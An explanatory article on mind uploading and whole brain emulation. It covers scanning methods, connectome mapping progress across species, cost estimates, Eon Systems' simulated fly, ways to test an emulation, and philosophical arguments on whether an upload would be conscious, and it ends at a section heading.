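# Mind uploading and the hardware advantage of digital minds over biological brains

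## What is mind uploading?

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a particular person's mind to a computer. In the version most writers discuss, technicians would scan the person's brain in enough detail to build a working software model of it, and then run the model. Nobody has done this to a human or any other mammal. Neuroscientists, philosophers and economists have still studied the idea seriously for nearly four decades, partly because a mind in software, unlike one in a brain, could be copied, paused and restarted, or moved to a faster machine.

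The software model is a whole brain emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail, and not only its outputs. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, the first full technical roadmap for the field, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) allow for a "species generic" emulation that would behave and learn as humans do without being recognisable as any particular person. They set a stricter standard for an individual emulation, which must retain most of the memories and skills of the original brain and resemble that brain more than any other. An upload is a running individual emulation made from a particular person's brain.

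"Digital mind" is a broader term than "upload". Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, uses it for any mind that runs on a computer, so that its substrate, the physical material in which it runs, is silicon instead of nerve tissue. The term covers both uploads and artificial general intelligence, a program with broad competence that engineers build from principles of their own. An upload would inherit a human psychology, including boredom and fatigue, and may be hard to alter sensibly because nobody wrote the code of the brain it came from. The designers of an artificial mind could use any algorithm that works, leave out boredom, and give the finished system its own design documents.

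### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. Branched projections called dendrites bring signals to a neuron's cell body, and a longer projection, the axon, carries signals away. When incoming signals push the cell's voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down the axon. The axon connects to other neurons at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary in strength, and their strengths change with use. Neuroscientists think this is how the brain stores much of what a person remembers and can do. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections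 between them.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people could copy a brain without first understanding how it produces thought. In their view, the builders need a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If those are right, the model should have memory and personality whether or not anyone can explain them.

The argument that whole brain emulation is feasible assumes scale separation, meaning that at some level of detail, a summary can replace everything that happens below that level without changing what happens above it. Computers have this property, so a programmer can emulate an old machine by reproducing its logic without modeling the currents in its chips. Turbulent fluids lack it, so predicting them requires simulating the smallest eddies. If brains also lack scale separation, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

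The roadmap lists eleven possible levels of detail for an emulation, from high-level mental modules down to quantum interactions. An informal poll of interested experts at the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap favoured levels four to six: spiking neurons, the ion channels and currents that produce the spikes, and the concentrations of chemicals inside the cell. Two participants thought a simpler model would do, and two thought early emulations might have to represent protein complexes. The poll did not settle the question, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still treats the required level of detail as an open question for experiment.

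### Scan, model, run

The first step is to scan the brain. Technicians fix the brain chemically to preserve its structure, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, so the resolution has to be finer than that. Electron microscopy shows the wiring well but reveals little about the molecules that set how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires, and fixed tissue doesn't show activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore add a step before the scan, recording neural activity in a living brain, because the same wiring can behave differently depending on properties that a wiring diagram leaves out.

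Next, software turns the images into a model. It aligns the sections, traces each neuron from one section to the next, finds the synapses and sorts the cells into types, while human proofreaders correct its errors. Each neuron then becomes a small set of equations. In an integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest in use, one number represents the cell's voltage. Inputs raise or lower this number depending on the strength of their synapses. When the number reaches a threshold, the model neuron emits a spike and the number resets. Hodgkin-Huxley models also track the opening and closing of the ion channels that generate the spike.

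A modeller can give each synapse a fixed strength or a rule that changes the strength with its history of spikes. An upload whose synapses never changed could hardly form lasting memories. Researchers adjust the model's unknown quantities until its activity matches recordings, if they have any. Otherwise they have to infer those quantities from structure alone, and many different values will fit the same structure.

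Finally, the computer runs the model, updating every neuron and synapse in small time steps. The model also needs a body to sense and act, either a robot or a simulated body in a simulated environment. Software converts light, sound and bodily signals such as hormones into input for the model neurons, and converts their output into speech or movement. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that modelling the brain and some parts of the body will be enough. Having a body also lets researchers test the model. If a model of a trained animal can't do what the animal had learned, something went missing in the scan or the modelling.

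### Simulation and emulation

In ordinary speech the two words are close to synonyms. Here the difference carries a lot of weight, and Sandberg and Bostrom state it formally. Let a system have an internal state *x*, receive inputs *I* and produce outputs *O*. Two rules describe it:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

The update rule *f* takes the system from one moment to the next, and the output rule gives its visible behaviour. Another system simulates it if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, the two systems' outputs agree within some tolerance. It emulates the original if the states of the two systems can also be paired one to one so that both follow the same update rule. An emulation therefore produces the right outputs for the same underlying reasons as the original.

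The strict version is too demanding for a brain, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. The roadmap therefore suggests requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Under this standard, the emulation may do something the original did not do, as long as the original could have done it.

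Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a diary. Suppose someone trains a large language model, a program that learns the statistical patterns of text, on a person's diary. The program may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory from the trace the event left there, or report that there is none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, since a great many different brains could have produced the same pages. Asimov Press illustrates the same distinction with an aeroplane, which flies without copying a bird's muscles and feathers.

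Some enthusiasts have proposed rebuilding people from lifelong recordings of what they saw, heard and did. Sandberg and Bostrom think this is unlikely to work. They estimate that such a recording would contain less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, while the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, each of which takes more than one bit to store. The recording would also have to determine which of some 10²² possible connections exist. Much of it would describe the person's surroundings and reveal little about the person.

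An emulation can be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain, and they treat accuracy as a separate measurement. A crude emulation could predict behaviour less well than a polished simulation, but it would have the right kind of internal structure to improve on.

### Three routes from brain to computer

Most writers expect destructive scanning to be the first route to mind uploading. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes a version in which technicians freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer and load the result into a computer model. The process destroys the brain, but dead tissue keeps still, so the microscope scans can take months or years. The upload might start running long after the scan.

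A scan that leaves the original alive has to image a moving brain. Sandberg and Bostrom cite measurements in cats in which each arterial pulse shifted the tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and breathing by up to 950. They find that magnetic resonance imaging is the only method from outside the skull that looks workable even in principle, because optical imaging cannot reach across the width of a brain and sufficiently intense X-rays would harm the tissue. However, the natural diffusion of water blurs magnetic resonance images below about 7.7 micrometres, roughly 150 times the width of the thinnest axons. One experiment they mention got below four micrometres, but took 30 hours.

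The alternative is to put the instruments inside the brain. One proposal is to place a trillion microscopic machines in or on the neurons and link them by a network of fibres. The fibres alone would have about 41% of the volume of the blood in the brain, and might obstruct blood flow.

Gradual replacement needs no separate scan. In what Chalmers calls nanotransfer, a tiny device attaches to a neuron, records its behavior and connections until it can imitate the cell, and then replaces it. The device moves from neuron to neuron until none of the original cells remain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier imagined a surgeon doing the work. In the version retold in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, a robot surgeon with billions of microscopic fingers monitors the exposed brain cells of a patient who is awake, simulates their activity, and removes them. In the passage quoted by The New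 York Review of Books, the robot repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty. It then withdraws its hand, the abandoned body dies, and the patient looks out from a new one.

Philosophers find this route useful in arguments because it has no obvious moment when consciousness would stop or one person would be replaced by another. It also looks like the hardest route to engineer. Sandberg and Bostrom note that the devices would have to measure a living, changing brain while replacing parts of it, and that anyone who could build them could also use them to take a brain apart and scan it. They do not expect the first upload to be made this way.

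### Copy, pause, delete, restore

Once a mind is software, a computer can save a snapshot of it, which is a record of its complete state at one moment, and later restart the mind from that snapshot. Snapshots make four operations possible, and a hypothetical example shows how they differ.

Suppose Ruth, a tax lawyer, has become an upload. On Monday at nine, when she is rested, the operator of her computer saves a snapshot and starts a second Ruth, called a copy, from it. Both have the same memories up to that moment, but they begin to diverge as one reads a client's accounts and the other reads a new court ruling. That night the operator pauses the copy, which means the computer keeps her state but stops updating it. When the computer resumes running her on Thursday, she experiences no gap in time.

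By Thursday evening she is worn out, and the operator deletes her. The first Ruth is still running and Monday's snapshot still exists, but whatever only the copy had learned is lost. On Friday the operator restores the snapshot. The new Ruth thinks it is Monday at nine and has never heard of the ruling.

If the operator had also erased the snapshot and the first Ruth, no Ruth would have been left to run, so anyone reading that someone has "deleted an upload" needs to know which copies remain. The example of the worn-out copy comes from Sotala, who follows the researcher Carl Shulman in describing uploads who work until they tire and are then replaced by a snapshot of their rested selves. Nothing similar is possible with a brain, because its cells keep working through sleep and anaesthesia and nobody can read out its state or write it back.

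### A short history

In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined synthetic parts replacing brain cells, and by the 1950s novelists were writing about minds stored in computers. Moravec brought a technical scenario to a wide readership in his book *Mind Children* (1988), which he reworked as an article the next year (Moravec (1989), in *After Life*). In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considered the economic effects of uploads arriving before human-level artificial intelligence. He predicted fast replication, falling wages and rising total wealth, and later called an upload an "em". In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom produced a roadmap of technologies and testable assumptions, deliberately leaving consciousness and identity to others. Sotala (2012) catalogued the advantages that a digital mind might have over a human one, beginning with the ability to move to better hardware. In 2025 Zanichelli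 and colleagues measured progress since the 2008 roadmap in five species, from a roundworm to humans, and estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

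## How close is science to emulating a brain?

Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal's brain, not even that of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 300 neurons. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all ten, and some features were missing from every model.

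An emulation needs recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its structure, and a model that combines the two. Mapping has advanced furthest. Recording is the hardest to scale up, because nobody knows how to monitor every neuron in a brain as large as a mouse's. To emulate a mammal, researchers will therefore have to infer what most of its neurons do from what they look like, which nobody can yet do reliably even in a worm.

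| Animal | Neurons | Largest share recorded at once | Map showing individual synapses | Most ambitious models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About 50% | Complete, for about ten animals | 136 neurons driving a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | About 80% | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | Single circuits; activity predictors |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Most of the brain's volume, but not cell by cell | Complete, for both sexes | Whole brain, with very simple neurons |
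| Mouse | About 70 million | Just over 1% | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% | Patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 100 neurons per probe | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00008% | Full-sized networks with estimated wiring |

### Recording activity

Most large recordings use calcium imaging. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires. They film the glow through a microscope. The method works best in larval zebrafish, which are transparent. Researchers have held the fish's head still in a gel and recorded neurons across about 80% of the brain at once.

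Those films capture roughly one frame per second, while a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, so they show which cells were active in a given second but not when each cell fired. Newer indicator proteins respond directly to voltage. One team used them to follow 25,000 to 33,000 zebrafish neurons at more than 200 frames per second, though it presented data from only one fish.

The worm is smaller but harder to film, because its body bends constantly and the software loses track of which cell is which. In one of the larger studies, researchers recorded about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 freely crawling worms, for 16 minutes each. In the fruit fly, air-filled tubes carry oxygen into the brain and scatter light. One group surgically removed the tubes and filmed the whole brain 28 times a second. But each point in those images was about 10 micrometres deep, while a typical cell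 body in the central brain is only two to six micrometres across.

The record for imaging neural activity in mice is about a million neurons at two frames per second, all near the surface of the cortex. Brain tissue scatters too much light to image single cells deeper than about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. In humans, researchers cannot ethically make the genetic changes that imaging requires, so they have to use electrodes. During brain surgery, a modern silicon probe can record about 100 neurons at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible.

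By one estimate, instruments can now capture about a hundred times as much neural data per second as they could in 2008. But no one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, and the longest recordings in every species cover less than a hundredth of the animal's life.

### Mapping structure

The first map of a worm's neural wiring took 15 years. The team traced neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed micrographs, and combined sections from several worms into one diagram. Software now does most of the tracing, and people mainly proofread the results. In 2018, reconstructing one fruit fly neuron took people an average of 11.2 hours. For the first complete map of an adult fly brain, published in 2024, proofreading took about 19 minutes per neuron, or 33 person-years in all.

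In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the publication of a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It is the largest finished map by number of neurons, though the 2025 report already counted an earlier release of it. Its main advance over the 2024 map is that it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes through the brain to the nerves that move the legs. They can also compare it with matching maps of female flies to see how much the wiring differs between individuals. Verifying and annotating a fly map still takes people years.

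The larval zebrafish will probably be the first vertebrate with a complete brain map. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the map within a year or two. A year later, Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread version as upcoming, although Google had released a preliminary dataset that combines brain activity and structure from the same fish. Such paired datasets are rare, and modellers need them to learn how a neuron's shape and connections relate to its behaviour.

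The largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living animal before slicing the tissue. By January 2025, proofreaders had finished only about 1,700 axons. Current projects aim to reconstruct ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the mouse brain.

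The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre. Surgeons removed it from a patient's temporal cortex during epilepsy surgery. The first release included only 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000. The 2025 report gives the sample's share of the brain as 0.00007% in one place and 0.000001% in another. The first figure is close, since a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 million cubic millimetres, which makes the share about 0.00008%. The second is about 80 times too small.

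The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. The lower figure doesn't apply to mammals, whose neurons are larger and more tangled. Correcting the nearby branches of a single axon from a mouse's cortex takes about 40 hours, or $400 for outsourced proofreaders at $10 an hour.

Storage is another obstacle. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a mouse brain would fill about one exabyte, which is a billion gigabytes. Images of a human brain would fill 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. One forecast put the world's digital storage capacity in 2025 at about 16,000 exabytes. One compression method shrinks electron microscope images by up to 128 times without harming the later tracing, which could reduce the total for a human brain to roughly 16 to 22 exabytes. Taking the images might be harder than storing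 them. At current speeds, scanning a human brain within ten years would require about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel.

### What a mouse map would cost

A 2023 plan for Wellcome, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, so the proofreading would cost $100–300 per neuron. A later claim puts the cost at about $100 million over five years, or about $1.40 per neuron, including imaging. One American project had a budget of $33 million to map ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, about a fiftieth of the whole.

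Proofreading would have to become almost fully automatic. The best evidence that it might is PATHFINDER, a Google system that reportedly lets people proofread 84 times as much tissue in the same time. Dividing Wellcome's estimate by 84 gives $83–250 million. At the low end, about $17 million would be left for everything else. The 84-fold gain comes from a preprint that used high-quality images from one type of microscope, and the gain may be smaller on other data.

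Imaging would also have to become much cheaper. Scanning a mouse brain would take about twenty of the fastest electron microscopes running day and night for four years. An advanced microscope can cost up to $10 million, so the microscopes alone could cost twice the budget.

The main alternative is expansion microscopy. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water, pulling the brain's structures far enough apart for an ordinary light microscope to resolve them. A method called LICONN enlarges tissue about 16-fold and shows synapses along with some of their proteins. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre with it took 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain. A faster system can image a whole expanded mouse brain in a day, but at a resolution far too coarse to trace every neuron.

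Barcoding might also save money. In PRISM, viruses make each neuron produce its own combination of up to 18 marker proteins, so that software can recognise two separated fragments as parts of the same cell. This made automatic tracing eight times more accurate in about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus. To label a whole brain, the viruses would have to reach nearly every neuron, but one of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of cells. The $100 million price is therefore a target, and reaching it would require several of these methods to work together on a volume about 50,000 times larger than PRISM's test sample.

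### Models so far

The most complete worm model is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It represents 136 neurons in fine detail, connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles, and feeds the body's movements back into the brain. The simulated worm moves towards a chemical in realistic zigzags. But the modellers had good electrical recordings for only five neurons and assigned values to the rest by functional group. They also used an optimisation program to adjust the properties of the synapses until the network's activity resembled a real worm's. The model shows that some set of values produces the behaviour, but the values in a living worm may be different.

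One team used the wiring of about 3,000 neurons from one zebrafish to build a simple model of the circuit that holds the eyes steady. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. This is encouraging because one animal's wiring revealed something about how the circuit works in others.

Mouse models cover only patches of cortex. One of the best has about 52,000 detailed neurons, whose connections the modellers inferred from many separate experiments. Human models are much larger but much less constrained by data. The Digital Twin Brain has 86 billion simulated neurons, as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses, compared with an estimated 164 trillion in the human neocortex alone. Its makers took the connection probabilities from brain scans that can't resolve single cells, and adjusted the model until it reproduced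 functional MRI signals, which average over hundreds of thousands of neurons. The project shows that computers can run a network of this size, but it doesn't bring anyone much closer to copying a particular brain.

### The embodied fly

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a video of a simulated fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Some press coverage called it an upload. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the work more modestly as an integration of published parts.

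The brain is a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. (Shiu is on Eon's team and is also a co-author of the 2025 report.) It contains about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. "Leaky" means that between inputs the voltage drains back towards its resting level:

τ d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*₀) + *R* *I*(*t*)

Here *u* is the cell's voltage, *u*₀ its resting level, *I* the incoming current, *R* the membrane's resistance, and τ the time constant that sets how quickly the voltage drains.

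Suppose a model neuron fires at 10 millivolts above rest, each input adds 6 millivolts, and the time constant τ is 20 milliseconds. Two simultaneous inputs add 12 millivolts, so the neuron fires. If the second input arrives 20 milliseconds after the first, the first has decayed to about 2.2 millivolts, the total is only 8.2, and the neuron does not fire. The model neuron is therefore sensitive to timing, but it has no branches, separate ion channels or chemistry.

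Shiu's model calculates the strength of a connection by multiplying the number of synapses between two neurons by a single constant for the whole brain. The sign is positive or negative depending on whether the sending neuron's predicted transmitter excites or inhibits other cells. The team tuned the constant on one known circuit, so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts reached about 80% of its maximum rate. With that one adjustment, the model agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly on feeding and grooming. This is the best evidence so far that wiring alone can reveal a good deal about function, at least in circuits that run fairly directly from sense to action.

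Eon connected this brain to NeuroMechFly, a published simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two take turns in steps of 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through the network.
3. The software reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, along with the motor neuron for the mouthparts. Two of the descending neurons control steering and another sets forward speed.
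4. Controllers in the body turn these readings into movement, and the movement changes what the fly senses next.

Eon Systems says that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

Much of what looks lifelike in the video comes from the fourth step. The brain model only signals whether to walk or turn, and walking controllers already trained to imitate real flies coordinate the six legs. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, many of which act in groups. Eon's team selected some of these and set by hand how strongly each one's activity affects the body. The team calls some of those choices somewhat arbitrary.

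The simulated fly's vision barely affects its behavior. A separate model predicts the activity of the visual system and passes it to the brain model, but Eon calls this input "decorative". Neurons that detect an approaching object do activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the body can't yet flee. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, so a fly that has just eaten would respond to sugar much as a starving one would.

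Eon's simulated fly isn't an upload, because it doesn't copy a particular fly. The brain's wiring comes from one female, the visual model combines two other sets of electron microscope images, and the body comes from an X-ray scan. Even genetically identical flies differ in habits that last for days, such as a preference for turning left or right. An uploaded fly should have the habits of the animal it came from, but Eon reports no test of this. The company also warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

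### Why a wiring map is not enough

The clearest evidence of what a connectome leaves out comes from the worm. In 2023, researchers activated individual neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. These chemicals include neuropeptides, small signalling molecules whose effects last from seconds to hours. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them.

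Electron microscopes often miss the molecules that set a synapse's strength, as well as gap junctions, the direct electrical links between neurons, which are only about two nanometres wide. A map also shows the brain at a single moment, while its wiring keeps changing. Synapses can change within minutes, and neurons' branches grow or shrink over days or weeks.

Modellers can try to fill in missing values by matching recordings, but very different sets of values can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, researchers need to intervene, for example with optogenetics. They give selected neurons light-sensitive proteins, switch those neurons on or off with light, and see which other cells respond. A fly's brain has about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, far too many to test. But only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, so the wiring map could cut the list to about two million. This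 assumes that neurons that don't share a synapse have little direct effect on each other, which the worm experiments give some reason to doubt.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn the relationship between structure and function in worms, fish and flies, where scientists can measure both, and then apply it to mammals, where they can measure only structure at scale. Early results suggest parts of this can work. LICONN's developers trained software to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the shape of the tissue alone. In 2026, a team led from Columbia University combined a partial map of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other data to explain how a circuit there learns to predict sensory signals. Januszewski and Jain, whose group took part, call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. But the proposal works only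 if rules learned from small animals also hold in human neurons. If they don't, a perfect human connectome would still leave most of the model's values unknown.

### How to test an emulation

The simplest test is to hide part of a recording and measure how well the model predicts it. ZAPBench, a public benchmark, contains two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish during nine tasks, with one task held back entirely for testing. The benchmark is useful, but its scores are easy to over-interpret. Researchers have tested it on an artificial neural network that takes only video of the brain as input and has no information about its wiring, so even a perfect score would make the network only a good simulation, not an emulation.

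These predictions also lose accuracy quickly. The best models trained on recordings from 284 worms stay accurate for only about 20 seconds. Their developers estimate that reaching about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

A stronger test is to silence a neuron in the animal and the same neuron in the model, then check whether both lose the same ability. Shiu's team made such comparisons for feeding and grooming. A full test would also put the embodied model in situations that its builders never used for tuning. To test memory, researchers could train a fly to avoid an odour, scan its brain, and check whether a model built from the scan avoids it too.

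Some of these tests would be impossible for a human upload. Friends could judge whether it talked and remembered like the original, but a good simulation might pass that test too. Researchers could learn little about the brain's 86 billion neurons from recordings of a few hundred.

### Preserved brains and forecasts

Fixed tissue can be stored before it is scanned, so some people hope to have their brains preserved now and scanned once the technology exists. In the laboratory, technicians pump fixative through an animal's blood vessels as they kill it. When a person dies of illness, blood flow may stop some time before anyone can pump in fixative, and the tissue starts to deteriorate. A preserved brain also comes with no recordings of its activity, so modelers would have to infer its function entirely from its structure.

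Whether this could work in principle depends on how the brain stores memories. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston et al., 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that long-term memories rest mainly on the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of their synapses, but respondents disagreed about which physical features a scan would have to capture. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that someone could extract memories from a static record of a brain's structure, and a similar chance that a preserved brain could yield a working emulation. This suggests that most neuroscientists are not confident in the idea but do not consider it absurd.

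The survey also asked when whole brain emulation would arrive. The median answers were around 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans. These are guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet, and expertise in neuroscience doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting it. Faster automatic proofreading could bring the mapping forward by decades, but the answer for the worm suggests it would help less with the rest of the problem. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, almost 60 years before the median date for its emulation.

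## Would an emulated brain be conscious?

Suppose engineers solve every technical problem, and an upload of Ruth, the tax lawyer, talks, remembers and works just as she would have. A being is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be it. There is something it is like for Ruth to taste coffee or have a headache, but presumably nothing it is like to be her pocket calculator. The upload will say that its virtual coffee tastes good. It may be experiencing that taste, or it may only be processing information about coffee.

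No instrument can determine whether an emulated brain would be conscious. Chalmers observes that if we knew everything about a system's physical workings, we might be able to tell whether it is alive and intelligent, but it seems we still wouldn't know what it experiences, if anything. He borrows the philosopher Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a neuroscientist who lives in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision but doesn't know what it is like to see red.

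Functionalists hold that mental states depend on how a system is organised and how it works, not on what it is made of. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious, in which case Ruth's upload experiences nothing, however well it works. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. Nobody can explain how a neuron produces experience or how a silicon chip could, and he knows of no principled difference between them that favours the neuron. This shows only that both are equally unexplained, and he tries to establish more with his main argument.

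### Replacing neurons one at a time

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the fullest version of the argument based on the gradual route to uploading. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) Chalmers argues that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. A system's functional organisation is its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the others and on outside input. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system would say or do. Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description is probably enough for a brain.

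He assumes the opposite of what he wants to prove and looks for trouble:

1. Suppose a silicon duplicate of a conscious person's brain has the same functional organisation but no experiences.
2. Surgeons could turn the person's brain into that duplicate in small steps, replacing each neuron with a chip that does the same job, so that the organisation never changes.
3. Experience must then disappear along the way, either at a single step or by fading over many.
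4. It is implausible that experience would disappear at a single step.
5. It is implausible that experience would fade.
6. So the duplicate probably has experiences after all.

If experience vanished at a single step in replacing neurons with chips, a surgeon could make a patient's whole visual field disappear and reappear by switching between one neuron and its chip. The surgeon could then repeat the experiment with smaller and smaller parts of that neuron, until the disappearance depended on a few molecules. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law of nature with such a jump.

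For the fading case, he imagines a man called Joe, halfway through the process, at a basketball game. Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms, complains about the noise and says his head is throbbing. In fact he experiences a faint pink, a distant rumble and a slight twinge. Joe is awake, attentive and as rational as anyone, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Some patients who have gone blind make a similar mistake and insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's is not.

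The philosopher John Searle accepted that experience might fade, but thought the patient would know. In a passage Chalmers quotes, the doctors hold up a red object. The patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that the patient's horror would have to exist somewhere in his brain. But every remaining neuron is doing exactly what it would have done without the chips, and Searle would be unlikely to attribute the new thoughts to the chips.

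This is a good answer to Searle, but it doesn't support the argument's weakest premise. The claim that experience wouldn't fade depends on the generalisation that rational beings are roughly right about their own experience, and all the evidence for that comes from brains. Nobody has observed what happens when the organisation stays the same and the material changes, and someone who thinks the material matters will expect the generalisation to fail in that case.

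Chalmers has a second thought experiment that makes this response harder to defend. Suppose he sees red where his silicon duplicate would see blue. If surgeons convert his brain a tenth at a time, his experience must change noticeably between at least one pair of neighbouring stages. The surgeons then install the silicon circuit responsible for that change in his head as a backup to his own tissue, with a switch between the two. Each flip of the switch changes the colour he sees when he looks at the apple on his desk, yet he notices nothing. Chalmers adds that the molecules in a brain change all the time while its organisation stays the same. If a change of material could alter experience unnoticed, everyone's experiences might be changing unnoticed now. A biological theorist can reply that swapping one protein molecule for another of the same kind is a much smaller change than swapping a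 cell for a chip.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't guarantee that uploads are possible. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can have the organisation that consciousness requires, and Chalmers accepts this. If no chip could do a neuron's job, a silicon duplicate of the brain couldn't exist.

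An upload would probably be a program on a general-purpose computer, not a brain made of chips with one for each neuron. To get from the chips to a program, Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people who follow rules. Each person then takes on more neurons and keeps written records of their states, until a single clerk is running the whole brain on paper. Chalmers thinks the experiences would survive, although they would belong to the system and not to the clerk. Many of the remaining disagreements are about this step from chips to a program.

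### Simulated storms

Searle also objected that a simulation is not the thing it simulates. A simulated storm, for example, doesn't make anything wet. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises a 2017 paper in which he treats consciousness as a biological feature of the brain, like digestion in the stomach or photosynthesis in a plant. On this view, a computer model of a brain produces no experience, just as a computer model of photosynthesis produces no sugar.

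Chalmers replies that some properties survive simulation. A simulated computer is still a computer, because computing depends only on organisation, whereas a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, because wetness depends on water. Searle's comparison therefore works only if consciousness is more like wetness than like computing. Chalmers takes the opposite view, based on the replacement argument.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, spell out what a simulation would need in order to count as the real thing. They start from a simple definition of a functional state. Let *x* be a system's current state and *w* any sequence of future inputs. Then

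*b*ₓ(*w*) = *o*(*δ*\*(*x*, *w*))

where *δ*\* gives the state the system reaches after those inputs and *o* gives its output in that state. Two states count as the same if *b* is the same for every possible *w*. This definition refers only to inputs and outputs, so it has an awkward result. An enormous lookup table, listing in advance what Ruth would say after every possible conversation, would have the same functional states as Ruth.

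Kanai and Ma therefore also consider the system's internal structure, asking how each part would respond if someone interfered with any other part. A lookup table fails this test because it has no part that corresponds to Ruth's visual cortex. A good emulation might pass, since silencing a group of model neurons should disturb the rest as it would in her brain. They also require the states to be real causal differences in the machine, not labels that an observer has attached to it. Without that condition, almost any physical object could count as running almost any program.

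If consciousness depends on a certain kind of internal causal organisation, then anything with that organisation is conscious, even if people call it a simulation. This is not a claim that any existing computer qualifies. But the argument does show that it isn't enough to object that a simulated storm gets nothing wet, and that an objector has to identify what the emulation lacks.

### Integrated information theory

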